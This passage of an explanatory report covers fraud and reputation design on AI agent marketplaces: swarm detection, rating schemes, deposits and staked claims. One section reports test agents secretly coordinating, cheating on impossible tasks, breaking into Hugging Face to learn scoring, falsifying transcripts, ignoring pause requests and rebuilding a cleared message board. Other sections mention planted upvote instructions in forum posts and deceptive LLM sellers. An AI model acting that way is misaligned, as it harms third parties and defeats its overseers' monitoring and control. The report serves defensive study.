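| Self-dealing | The same operator on both sides | Plausible, if the detector could have established who the operator was |
| Reciprocal loop | An average price of $0.01 per call | Weak, as a low price is not a loop |
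| Refund farming | 52 failed calls | Weak, as under 1% of the swarm's calls failed, compared with about 10% of all others |

The evidence that the accounts have a common owner is their similar names, their rapid creation and their exclusive dealings with one seller. Rapid creation alone shows only that somebody used a script, which an honest company with eight agents might also do. The exclusive dealings are much stronger evidence. Some of the company's figures are inconsistent (those for the separate batches of buyers add up to 6,052 calls), but the difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

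The detectors now run every five minutes, and Agoragentic has added tests that check whether the scan is scheduled. It also excludes banned accounts and its own test traffic from its published statistics.

### An attack without a human organiser

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

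No human told the agents to work together or to attack Hugging Face. The test included tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and many agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

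Some agents began organising the others. One took over the notes of an earlier agent with the same task and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. METR found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with this agent. The agents agreed on signals for pausing or vetoing a step, and began signing messages after one accidentally impersonated another. Some also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. The agents still sometimes obstructed each other and ignored requests to pause.

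Humans did create the conditions for this. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once with some of its usual safeguards switched off, and about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same research model. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were supposed to collaborate. The attack shows that agents with a common problem and a way to exchange messages can organise themselves, but not how often agents with different owners and models would do so. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) reconstructs another case of unintended coordination, on a third-party wiki.

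METR's account has limits. Its investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, using one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The attacking agents had also falsified some recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts, although the only cases METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique.

Most of the methods above would have helped little. The agents had the same owner, similar tasks and mostly the same model from the start, so every pair already looked linked for innocent reasons. The pattern of who sent messages to whom did change. Reid and colleagues mention a proposal to map which agents influence which others and watch for concentrations of capability, though such monitoring is still at the research stage. A marketplace could start by checking its own message channels for agents that suddenly begin taking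 instructions from strangers.

People also have to recognise what an alert means. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity. According to OpenAI's technical report, its responders traced this to agents using an improvised message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. The company cleared the board in early July while repairing the service that hosted it. The agents rebuilt it within days, and OpenAI did not detect the new activity until 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had by then disclosed the break-in, without knowing which model was responsible.

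OpenAI says that its current monitors, which read the agents' reasoning, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. But the monitors were not running on these tests, and OpenAI made the claim with hindsight. A marketplace also could not use such monitors on outside agents.

Belonging to a group does not prove that an agent did anything wrong. Some agents read the board and refused to take part, and about 500 of the 1,200 never joined the attack. An operator that finds a similar group could briefly pause all its members to stop the harm, but should penalise only those whose own records show they took part.

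## Computing reputation scores and protecting them from manipulation

Most agents on a marketplace are never investigated, but other agents still have to decide whether to hire them or buy from them. A reputation score, a number computed from an agent's past dealings, lets a buyer benefit from what earlier buyers learned. It also makes agents lose business for misconduct, even when the operator imposes no penalty. A high score brings in money, so some owners will try to fake one. Their agents can open accounts, trade with each other and write reviews for fractions of a cent.

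### Building a score step by step

The beta score needs only two counts:

score = (g + 1) / (g + b + 2)

Here g is the number of good dealings and b the number of bad ones. The extra 1 and 2 count as one imaginary good dealing and one imaginary bad one for every agent, so a single success does not produce a perfect score. The result estimates the chance that the next dealing will go well, assuming every success rate was equally likely before the agent began trading.

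| Record | Score |
|---|---|
| No dealings | 0.50 |
| 1 good | 0.67 |
| 9 good, 1 bad | 0.83 |
| 90 good, 10 bad | 0.89 |
| 1 good, 4 bad | 0.29 |

The last agent can raise its score from 0.29 to 0.50 by opening a new account, and any agent with more bad dealings than good ones can also gain this way. The operator can remove the last agent's incentive by giving new accounts a lower starting score. With four imaginary bad dealings instead of one, the formula becomes (g + 1) / (g + b + 5). A newcomer then scores 0.20, and so does the agent with one good dealing and four bad ones, so it gains nothing by opening a new account. But an honest newcomer then needs 11 good dealings in a row to reach 0.75, compared with two under the original formula.

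The beta score also reacts slowly when a good agent turns bad. Suppose an agent completes 40 good dealings before an outsider hijacks it, and the next five go badly. Its score is still 0.87. The operator can correct this by reducing the weight of every past dealing by 10% each time a new one arrives. The 40 good dealings then count as about 5.8 and the five bad ones as about 4.1, which gives a score of 0.57. Once the owner regains control, 20 more good dealings bring the score back to 0.88. If the weights shrank each day instead of with each dealing, a dishonest agent could stay idle until its score returned to 0.50.

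Such an agent could instead earn its 20 good dealings by selling something for a cent, so the operator should also weight dealings by value. Suppose an agent delivers 100 orders worth $1 each and then keeps the money for a $500 order. Counting orders gives it a score of 0.98. Counting one unit for every $10 gives it 10 good units and 50 bad ones, for a score of 0.18. Weighting by value doesn't stop two colluding accounts from passing the same $500 back and forth to build a record of large sales, though on a marketplace that keeps 5% of each payment, as Agoragentic did, each fake sale would cost them $25. It also doesn't stop an agent from using an honestly earned score to commit one large fraud, which deposits are better suited to prevent.

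An agent may be good at one job and bad at another. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gives the example of choosing an agent to audit the security of financial software that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, but only 10 security tasks, which were checked by automated scanners. The other has completed only 50 debugging tasks, but also 30 security audits with an 85% success rate, all reviewed by experts. A single score would probably rank the first agent higher. AgentReputation ranks the second higher because it keeps a separate record for each kind of task and gives expert reviews more weight than automated checks.

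AgentReputation presents a design but no experiments, and Chishti and colleagues do not specify how much more an expert review should count. Keeping separate records also leaves less evidence in each one. An agent with 60 dealings across six kinds of task averages ten of each, so the operator needs categories broad enough to contain a useful number of dealings.

### Passing trust through a network

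All these formulas give every rater the same influence, so an owner with 50 accounts gets 50 votes. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina introduced in 2003 for file-sharing networks, gives more influence to raters whom others trust. Each agent divides one unit of trust among the agents it has dealt with, in proportion to its good dealings minus its bad ones. If the bad ones outnumber the good, the share is zero. A computer then repeats the following calculation for every agent until the scores stop changing:

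tⱼ = (1 − a) × Σᵢ cᵢⱼtᵢ + a × pⱼ

Here tⱼ is the score of agent j, and cᵢⱼ is the share of agent i's trust that goes to agent j. The last term reserves a fixed fraction a of all trust for agents that the operator trusts in advance, and pⱼ is j's share of that fraction. In the example below, a is 0.2 and the operator trusts only agent A in advance.

| Agent | Where its trust goes | Score |
|---|---|---|
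| A | All to B | 0.41 |
| B | 80% to A, 20% to X | 0.33 |
| X | All to Y | 0.15 |
| Y | All to X | 0.12 |

X and Y belong to one fraudster, who sold something to B and otherwise trades only with himself. Together they hold about 26% of all trust. Without the reserved fraction, they would eventually hold all of it, because trust would keep arriving from B and never leave. With the reserved fraction, the fraudster can add a thousand accounts behind X and still have only that 26% to divide among them. To get more, he has to win more trust from A or B.

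EigenTrust also has weaknesses. A buyer gives a trust score of zero both to strangers and to agents it has caught cheating. Every buyer also has the same total amount of trust to give, so a buyer with only one good dealing gives all of it to that seller, while a buyer with a hundred suppliers divides it among them.

EigenTrust gives each agent a single score that is the same for everyone. A personalised score starts from the observer's own dealings, so two buyers can see different scores for the same seller. This makes sense when one buys translations and the other buys security audits. It also helps against Sybil attacks, in which an attacker creates many fake accounts. Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no useful score can withstand such attacks if it depends only on the shape of the network and treats all participants alike. The attacker can use fake accounts to copy the entire network,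 including its best-rated agent, and the scoring rule then has to rate the copy as highly as the original. A score therefore has to start from someone the attacker cannot copy, such as the observer or agents chosen by the operator.

### Ratings on the ERC-8004 registries

Anyone can list an agent on the ERC-8004 registries, and anyone except the agent's registered owner or operator can rate it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on three blockchains, from the registries' launch in late January and early February 2026 to 13 May. The data include 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings.

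| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
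| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The study's abstract describes the listed services as "live", but the percentages are based on declarations in the registration files, so the share of agents that actually work may be lower.

The ratings are hard to compare because the registry lets reviewers enter almost any number under any label. Some reviewers rate from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, sometimes under the same label. On Base, hundreds of entries record revenue in dollars, averaging about $1,640. If a buyer's software averages every entry it finds, it can combine dollar amounts and ratings out of five in the same score.

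The lack of limits also makes false accusations easy. To move an agent with n ratings and an average of m to any target τ, an attacker needs a single rating of

v = (n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to 0.

Restricting ratings to between 0 and 100 prevents this, but attacks remain cheap. Raising the average of n ratings from m to τ takes n(τ − m) / (100 − τ) ratings of 100, rounded up. For the median agent, one rating of 100 was enough to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the chain, needed no more than five. Pulling the most-rated agent below 90 would take 171 ratings of 0, which would cost about 46 cents at Base's median fee. Replacing the average with the median would force the attacker to submit roughly as many fake ratings as there are real ones, but that would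 still cost only about $4.

By comparison, the median agent on Base with traceable payments had received about $0.70, or 259 times the median cost of manipulating its score. This comparison is rough because Xiong and colleagues left out the many payments they could not assign to a particular agent. Including them could raise or lower the median.

Reviewers rarely gave evidence that they had used the agent they rated. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each chain came with neither a payment proof nor a link to a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never made the kind of payment that agents there normally use. A few hundred ratings on Base came with a purported payment proof, but 92.6% of these were from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings without evidence. The registry doesn't check these proofs, so a fraudster can make one up.

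### How certain the coordination figures are

To find coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced who had funded their accounts. A new blockchain account usually needs some of the chain's currency to pay fees, and the public ledger records which account sent it first. The researchers grouped reviewers whose first money came from the same account, either directly or through a chain of other accounts. They also joined groups on different blockchains if the same account had funded them.

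The evidence of coordination is strong for the largest groups of reviewers. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all ratings on that chain. They gave a score of exactly 70 in 73% of those ratings. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction.

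The evidence is much weaker when two reviewers share only a funder. The method ignores smart contracts as funders, but a company can also send money to unrelated customers from an ordinary account. Some platforms set up agents for other people. For example, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 new agent identities and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses. A testing firm that rated agents honestly from several accounts would also count as coordinated.

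Xiong and colleagues call the groups "candidate" campaigns and give no error rate, so the percentages are better read as the share of reviewers who may not be independent than as the share who are dishonest. Not all the flagged ratings promoted the agents they rated. Where other ratings remained, removing the flagged ones lowered scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but raised them by a median of 9 points on BNB Smart Chain. The study did not examine whether anyone lost money because of a manipulated score.

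The designers of ERC-8004 warn against relying on the plain average and expect outside services to filter the ratings. But discarding every flagged rating on Base would leave most rated agents with no ratings. Xiong and colleagues recommend a fixed scale for each kind of rating, a median or similar average, and a limit on each reviewer's influence, since one reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times. They also want the registry to verify payments and treat reviewers with a common funder as one. They did not test these changes, and the last one would discount ratings from honest reviewers who share a funder.

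### Rating providers by payments

If reviews are too easy to fake, a marketplace can look at what agents pay for instead. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates providers using only the public record of payments. All four researchers did the work at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar used for most of these payments, so Circle could profit if the method made people more willing to let agents buy things.

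The dataset contains 66 million payments made between 23 March and 26 August 2026 through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for individual web requests. The payments came from 162,882 buyers and totalled $6.1 million, and the median payment was one cent.

Anduin starts with the providers a buyer already pays, finds their other customers, and looks at where else those customers spend their money. Suppose a buyer's agent has paid a translation service, T, and is considering two new providers, H and F. H is honest, but F belongs to an attacker with 100 fake customer accounts.

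| Candidate | Buyer paid T | Other customers paid T | They paid the candidate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | $4 | $8 (one real customer) | $8 | $4 |
| F | $4 | $1 (100 fake customers, one cent each) | $100,000 | $1 |

The score is the maximum flow, the largest amount that could pass from the buyer to the candidate. Because the three payments form a chain, the smallest one sets this amount. For H, the smallest is the buyer's own $4. For F, it is the $1 that the fake customers paid T. The $100,000 doesn't raise the score because the attacker only moved it between his own accounts.

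This holds for networks of any size. The maximum flow can never exceed the total width of any set of pipes that separates the buyer from the candidate. The fake customers' payments to the buyer's existing providers form such a set, so

score of F ≤ money the attacker has paid to providers the buyer already uses

This bound doesn't depend on the number of fake accounts. An attacker who wants F to reach a score of $4 has to pay T at least $4.

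The plain maximum flow also can't exceed the buyer's total spending, so many candidates reach that ceiling and tie. Ramji and colleagues therefore prefer an amplified version, which counts the buyer's payment to T once for each customer who has paid both T and the candidate. Suppose a second real customer has paid T and H $1 each. The plain score for H stays at $4, but the amplified score rises to $8. The score for F stays at $1, because the fake customers' payments to T still limit it.

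The researchers tested each rating rule on the payment record up to 21 June, checking whether it would have ranked a buyer's next new provider first. Only 813 of the 136,646 buyers tried a suitable new provider within 30 days. The researchers also calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to rank first for all 813 buyers.

| Ranking rule | Next new provider ranked first | Cost of first place for all 813 buyers | Share of their total spending |
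|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | 526% |
| Number of customers who share a provider with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 | 0.9% |
| Plain maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | 11% |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | 20% |

Ramji and colleagues highlight that Anduin's first choice was right for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% when ranking by number of customers. They also highlight that an attack on Anduin would cost 20% of the buyers' spending, compared with 0.9% for a different rule. That rule predicts almost as well as Anduin, so Anduin's main advantage over it is resistance to attack. The 23.6% and 20% figures also come from different versions of Anduin. The first is for a version that dampens large payments, and the second is for the version in the table, which was right for 22.8% of buyers.

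An attacker could reach the top 25 in the ranking by number of customers for $310, although that ranking looks very secure in the table because one provider had an enormous lead. Reaching the top 25 for every buyer under the amplified flow would not cost much more, at $554. Individual buyers can also be cheap targets. The biggest spender in the test had paid $12,612, and an attacker could take first place in its ranking for $291, or 2.3% of that amount. The same attack would cost $1.86 under the rule that counts customers with a shared provider.

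The bound assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already uses. If the attacker owned T, the fake customers' payments would return to the attacker, and the attack would cost only transaction fees. At a median price of one cent, an attacker could sell a cheap, genuine service to many buyers and later use it to promote a fraudulent one. The bound also assumes that no honest customer has ever paid the fraudulent provider. The attacker may also have a use for the translations, so the payments to T aren't necessarily a pure loss.

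Anduin also treats every payment as a sign of trust, including one to a seller who never delivered. About half of the buyer–provider pairs had only one payment between them, possibly because the customer was disappointed. A version that counted the days on which a customer had paid predicted better, at 25.5%. It is also harder to fake quickly, because an attacker would have to keep paying for days or weeks.

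### Capping the money at risk

Anduin helps a buyer choose a provider but does not limit how much the buyer spends. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) treats trust as a spending limit. If one agent trusts another with $10, payments that rely on that link can total at most $10 at a time. A payment goes through only if the links from the buyer to the seller, directly or through other agents, have enough unused trust. AgentValve then reserves the payment amount on every link until the buyer reports how the deal went.

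| Buyer's report | Reserved trust | Other effect |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Available again | The buyer's direct trust in the seller grows by the amount paid |
| Neutral, or no report in time | Available again | None |
| Bad | Permanently removed from every link used | None |

Suppose two honest agents each trust a fraudster with $10 and no other honest agent trusts him. Every payment from an honest buyer to the fraudster must pass through one of these two links, so honest buyers can have at most $20 at risk with him at any moment, however many fake accounts he creates and however much those accounts trust each other. In a simulation with 10,000 fake accounts, the amount at risk didn't change, while two rules based on total feedback would have authorised 10,000 times as much. The design guarantees this limit, so the simulation mainly confirms that the program works as intended.

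The limit caps the amount at risk at one moment, not losses over time. If a buyer fails to notice a fraud before the deadline, the trust becomes available again and the fraudster can take another $20. AgentValve also relies on its initial agents being honest, and good reports from deceived buyers raise the limit.

False accusations are a risk here too. A malicious buyer could pay for good work and report it as bad, which would destroy trust between the honest agents along the route. AgentValve limits this damage by restricting the number of links in a route. With a maximum of six links, an attacker who pays honest agents $10 can destroy at most $50 of trust between them. On ERC-8004, by contrast, one rating costing a fraction of a cent could ruin a record of any length. However, AgentValve's limit is based on gross payments, so an attacker who obtains refunds pays less for the same damage.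 A seller who wants revenge for a bad report can only reduce the trust it has placed in the buyer.

Zhang and colleagues built a small network of 1,055 agents from Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments on it. At most 50 went through, and 44 would have failed under any route limits because the network didn't contain enough trust. Nearly all payments succeeded in denser simulated networks, so AgentValve may become more useful as a market grows. Approving a common payment on Ethereum costs between $0.04 and $0.21, more than the median payment in the Anduin data, so AgentValve would suit larger purchases better, at least on Ethereum.

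### Agents as judges of one another

A forum has no payments to analyse, so it has to rely on its members' votes. On Moltbook, agents can vote posts up or down, but *Form Without Function*, a 2026 study of the forum, found almost no downvotes. If nobody votes against bad posts, a post's vote count mostly reflects how many agents saw it. A scam with 1,000 readers can collect more upvotes than good advice with ten. Developers train many models to be agreeable, which may partly explain the lack of downvotes, but agents may also never have considered whether to downvote.

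Attackers can also hijack other people's agents to gain votes. Some of the Moltbook posts described earlier contained hidden instructions to upvote them. The hijacked agents belong to real, separate owners, so checking identities or tracing funding would not expose them. The forum could remove votes that agents cast immediately after reading a post containing instructions.

Some evidence suggests that agents can use reputation well when they have a reason to. In *Beyond the Tragedy of the Commons* (2025), Siyue Ren and colleagues present RepuNet, a system in which agents form opinions of each other from their own dealings and from gossip, then decide whom to keep dealing with. In two simulated settings, RepuNet helped agents keep cooperating. Cooperative agents formed clusters, and agents that exploited others ended up isolated. The agents also preferred to pass on good news about others,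 which resembles the lack of downvotes on Moltbook.

The simulated agents followed the experimenters' rules, and none spread gossip through large numbers of fake accounts, so these results don't establish that RepuNet would work on an open platform. Gossip also makes false accusations hard to trace. A marketplace that uses it should record who made each claim and count each claim once, however many agents repeat it.

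When buyers and sellers rate each other, fear of retaliation can suppress complaints and greatly inflate scores. Suppose 20 of an agent's 100 dealings go badly. Half of the satisfied customers leave a rating, but only a tenth of the dissatisfied ones do, because they expect a bad rating in return. The agent then has 40 good ratings and two bad ones, which gives a beta score of 0.93. If every customer had left a rating, the score would be 0.79.

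The operator can reduce retaliation by hiding ratings until both sides have submitted theirs or a deadline has passed. It can also rely less on voluntary ratings. A marketplace often has records of whether a parcel arrived, whether a customer asked for a refund and whether the same customer came back. These records include customers who don't leave ratings, although an agent's owner can still fake them by using accounts on both sides of a deal.

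To guard against false accusations, the marketplace can accept complaints only from customers who paid, and limit how much any one owner can lower a score. A serious accusation should go through the investigation described earlier before it fully affects the score. In the meantime, the operator can mark the transaction as disputed, so that buyers learn of the complaint without the seller losing its standing over an unproven claim.

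### Newcomers and popular agents

Every system described here has trouble with newcomers. Anduin can't rate anything for a buyer that has never paid anyone, and it can't rate a provider until another customer who has a provider in common with the buyer has tried it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a list of approved providers. AgentValve lets a new provider pay a non-refundable fee for an equal amount of initial trust. An attacker gains nothing by splitting the fee among many fake accounts, but an honest provider without money is shut out. Chishti and colleagues mention larger deposits, restricted first jobs and demonstration tasks, and say that finding the right balance needs experiments.

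A marketplace could reserve a small share of its low-value orders for newcomers. If each verified owner can receive these orders for only one trial period, fraudsters can't get another by opening new accounts. The operator should also tell buyers how many dealings a score is based on, because a score of 0.50 could belong to a newcomer or to an agent that has failed in half of 1,000 dealings.

Newcomers also face competitors that are popular mainly because buyers see them first. Suppose two providers each satisfy 90% of their customers, but the one listed first gets 90 orders and the other gets 10. The first then has 81 good dealings and 9 bad ones, which gives it a beta score of 0.89, while the second has 9 and 1, which gives it 0.83. A marketplace that ranks by score would keep sending most orders to the first, and one that ranks by number of customers would favour it even more. The operator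 can correct this by showing providers in random order when their scores are too close to tell apart.

Testing a score against buyers' choices doesn't show whether it measures quality. Anduin's results measure whether buyers went on to pay a provider, and they might have done so because it was well known. To find out, the operator could place test orders with randomly chosen providers from every score range and have experts judge the work. If providers with a score of 0.9 do no better than those with 0.6, buyers have no good reason to prefer the higher-scoring ones.

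## Setting penalties and deposits so that cheating does not pay

An agent with an excellent reputation score can still use it to commit one large fraud. Whether the fraud is profitable depends on how much it brings in, how likely the operator is to punish it, and how much the agent's owner would then lose.

### The deterrence condition

Let G be the gain from cheating, p the chance that the operator catches and sanctions it, and L the owner's loss if that happens. Cheating does not pay if

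p × L ≥ G, or equivalently L ≥ G / p

Suppose an owner would gain $500 from false refund claims. If the chance of a sanction is 20%, the sanction has to cost the owner at least $2,500 to keep cheating from paying. If the chance is 50%, $1,000 is enough. These amounts include any money the operator takes back, so if it recovers the $500, the additional penalty only has to be $2,000 in the first case and $500 in the second.

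The chance of a sanction, p, is usually lower than the detector's catch rate. If a detector catches 40% of frauds and reviewers confirm half of those, p is 20%. An owner who keeps cheating until the operator stops it would collect $500 five times on average, or $2,500, so the required loss is also $2,500.

Wrongful penalties weaken deterrence because honest owners risk them too. If the operator wrongly penalises 5% of honest owners, cheating raises the risk of a penalty by only 15 percentage points, and the loss needed to deter cheating rises to $3,333. Honest owners would then lose an average of $167 each to the operator's mistakes. With better detection and review, the operator can deter the same fraud with a smaller penalty.

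For collusion, the operator can also raise p by rewarding confessions. Idowu and colleagues suggest granting immunity to the first colluding agent that reports the others and hands over its logs. Competition authorities do this with companies. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European price-fixing cartel it belonged to.

### What an owner can lose

A platform can write a $2,500 fine into its terms, but an owner who can walk away will not pay it. Such an owner loses at most

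L = D + I + R

where D is the deposit, I is the cost of a new identity, and R is the extra income the old reputation would have brought. With a deposit of $300, an identity cost of $20 and $400 of lost income, the total is $720. At a 20% chance of a sanction, this deters only frauds worth up to $144. To deter the $500 fraud, the operator would have to raise the deposit to $2,080. It could ask for less if it had verified who the owner was and could collect the fine in court.

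### When a good reputation makes betrayal tempting

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) shows that owners with more reputation to lose can behave worse, although the formula suggests they will behave better. In the paper's model, reputation has a level (how good the ratings are) and a maturity (how much history supports them), and both attract business. An agent can stay honest and earn a fee on that business in every period, or it can betray its customers once, keep part of the money they have entrusted to it, and start again with almost no reputation. More business therefore increases both the fees it can expect and the amount it can steal.

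If each dealing changes the reputation only slightly, the advantage of betrayal over permanent honesty is

T = (θ − d)v − c + N − (f − ad)v / (1 − β)

Here v is the business the agent handles in each period, θ the share it can steal, d the deposit as a share of v, and c the cost of re-entering the market. N is the value of starting again, f the fee, a the cost of locking up one dollar for one period, and β the value the owner places today on a dollar earned one period later. Betrayal is profitable if T is positive.

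The table uses values from the paper's numerical examples (θ = 0.7, f = 0.06, β = 0.9 and a = 0.03) and a maximum business of $1,000 a week. Re-entry then costs $50.

| Weekly business and deposit | Value of staying honest | Value of betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| $300, no deposit | $180 | $165 |
| $1,000, no deposit | $600 | $655 |
| $1,000, 10% deposit | $570 | $555 |

Without a deposit, this agent stays honest while it is small and cheats once its business exceeds about $446 a week. Each additional dollar of business lets it steal 70 cents, but the future fees on that dollar are worth only 60 cents. In general, growth makes cheating more tempting when θ is greater than f / (1 − β). If the owner were more patient (β = 0.95), the future fees on each dollar would be worth $1.20, so a better reputation would make the agent more reliable.

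In this example, a deposit of about 8% of weekly business makes honesty the better choice at every size. The deposit can be far below the 70% the agent could steal because an agent that steals also gives up its future fees. Gatta and colleagues solved the full model numerically with deposits of up to 30%, and a high enough deposit again removed every case in which betrayal paid.

In the model, a cheating agent always forfeits its deposit. If the operator took it only half the time, the required deposit in the example would rise from 8% to about 27%, even if the agent lost its reputation every time. The deposit more than triples because honest agents bear the cost of locking up the larger sum, which makes honesty less profitable.

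Even the 10% deposit costs an honest agent $3 a week, or 5% of its $60 fee. Gatta and colleagues find that a larger deposit can also reduce the effort an honest agent puts into its work, because extra business brings in less profit. They recommend the smallest deposit that prevents betrayal, and suggest that platforms could pay interest on it. They do not address what happens if the deposit costs more than the fee. An honest agent would then lose money on every job and might as well cheat or leave.

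Forcing an agent to start again from almost nothing after a betrayal generally deterred betrayal in more situations than letting it keep its account with a lower score. These results are theoretical, and to apply them an operator would have to estimate how much each agent could steal and how patient its owner is.

### Deposits, delayed payment and escrow

An operator can hold money in several ways, and the burden falls on different people.

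| Method | Money at stake | Usual time of release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | The owner's savings | When the account closes without open complaints | Several frauds at once can be worth more than the deposit |
| Delayed payment | The seller's recent income | After a fixed number of days | Buyers may discover the fraud too late |
| Escrow | The buyer's payment | When someone accepts the work | That person may be mistaken or dishonest |
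| Money-backed claim | The seller's stake on one statement | When the time for challenges ends | The seller can leave false claims unbacked |

A deposit covers the whole account, so the operator has to limit how much business the account has open at once. A $2,500 deposit would not deter an owner from running ten $500 frauds on the same day, even if the operator were certain to catch them all.

With delayed payment, the amount at stake grows with the seller's business. A seller that earns $200 a day and waits 14 days for its money has about $2,800 at stake. Delayed payment suits newcomers who can't afford a deposit, although they still have to pay their suppliers while they wait.

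Escrow reduces the gain from cheating, since a seller that delivers nothing is not paid. In ERC-8183, a draft standard for agent payments on Ethereum proposed in February 2026, a client pays into escrow, a provider submits the work, and an evaluator decides whether to release the payment or refund it. But a provider that also controlled the evaluator could approve its own worthless work.

### Sellers who back their claims with money

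With a money-backed claim, a seller who advertises a product as high quality stakes money on that statement. A buyer who receives something worse can challenge the statement and collect the stake. The seller cannot avoid the loss by changing names afterwards, because the money is already locked up.

Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025), in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, tested this with 250 people, who bought products from AI sellers over up to seven rounds. Half the buyers used a market that had only ratings, and the other half used one where sellers could also back their claims. After each round, sellers in both markets could change their brand name for free and erase their ratings.

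A companion paper, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), describes the payoffs. Sellers claimed that every product was high quality. A product backed by a truth warrant sold for 12 instead of 10, and its seller staked 8.

| What the seller does | Profit per sale |
|---|---|
| Delivers low quality, claim not backed | 8 |
| Delivers high quality, claim backed | 6 |
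| Delivers high quality, claim not backed | 4 |
| Delivers low quality, claim backed, buyer challenges | 2 |

A seller who backs a false claim earns 4 more than an honest one if nobody challenges it, and loses a stake of 8 if somebody does. By the deterrence condition, backing a false claim has no advantage over honesty once buyers challenge at least half of such sales. The companion paper derives a stricter rule, which requires a stake large enough that the cheat loses money. The stake of 8 did not meet that rule, but deterrence only requires that a cheat earn less than an honest seller.

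Mehta and colleagues report that staked claims limited the sellers' deception. In the companion paper, backing a claim was associated with a first sale more than three rounds earlier and with 0.31 more units sold per product in each round, compared with 0.16 for reputation. The paper calls backing nearly twice as effective as reputation, but the two are hard to compare because a seller either backs a claim or doesn't, while its net rating can rise by many points. If the calculation used simple counts of ratings, two more positive ratings would have been associated with about the same increase in sales as backing. Sellers also chose which products to back, so those products may have differed in other ways.

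Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced the human buyers with agents in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on the older model GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Sellers earned $6 on a low-quality item sold as high quality, compared with $4 on a high-quality item sold honestly. Backing a false claim put an $8 stake at risk, so it earned less on average than honest selling once buyers challenged more than a quarter of such sales.

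With ratings alone, an average of 45.8 sales per run were deceptive, about 13% of the total. When sellers could back their claims, the average fell to 14, or 3%. Sellers' profits and buyers' benefits both rose. There were only five runs of each market, and the number of deceptive sales varied widely between runs.

The stake may not have deterred the sellers by making them calculate their losses. The buyers could afford everything on offer and bought it all, so a seller interested only in profit could have left its false claims unbacked and kept the full $6. The sellers may have behaved better because the rules emphasised honest claims, or because they expected buyers to avoid unbacked products.

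Lei and colleagues also put the sellers under financial pressure and let them exchange messages. Money-backed claims almost eliminated deception when the pressure came from higher platform fees or debt. During a price war they made little difference, with 8.0 deceptive sales per run compared with 9.8 under ratings alone. An operator should check whether its stakes still deter deception when profit margins shrink.

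Buyers can also trust a stake too much. AEI, an American think tank, warns that people may find a false claim more credible when money backs it, at least until someone challenges it. A fraudster could exploit this by staking money on claims that buyers can't easily check.

### Who decides on a forfeiture

In Mehta and colleagues' experiment, an "oracle" that always knew the true quality decided every challenge. It stood in for a jury of other users, which platforms such as the Chinese delivery service Meituan already use for some disputes. Real juries make mistakes, so the results show only how well money-backed claims can work when every judgement is correct.

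Those mistakes matter because buyers can lie too. Suppose a challenge costs $1 and a successful one pays $8, as in Lei and colleagues' market. False challenges are profitable if the jury upholds more than one in eight. Raising the fee to $2 would raise this threshold to one in four, but an honest buyer would then need to be more than 25% sure of winning before complaining. The operator could instead refund the fee after a successful challenge and charge more for a proven lie.

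The operator could also pay buyers only what they lost and put the rest of the forfeited money in a compensation fund. This makes false challenges less profitable and stops a fraudster from recovering most of a forfeited deposit through fake accounts that pose as victims. The operator should not keep the money, since it would then profit from finding sellers guilty. In the companion paper's design, the platform keeps the challenge fees, which would pay for the jury but also give the platform a reason to welcome disputes.

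### Whom a penalty deters

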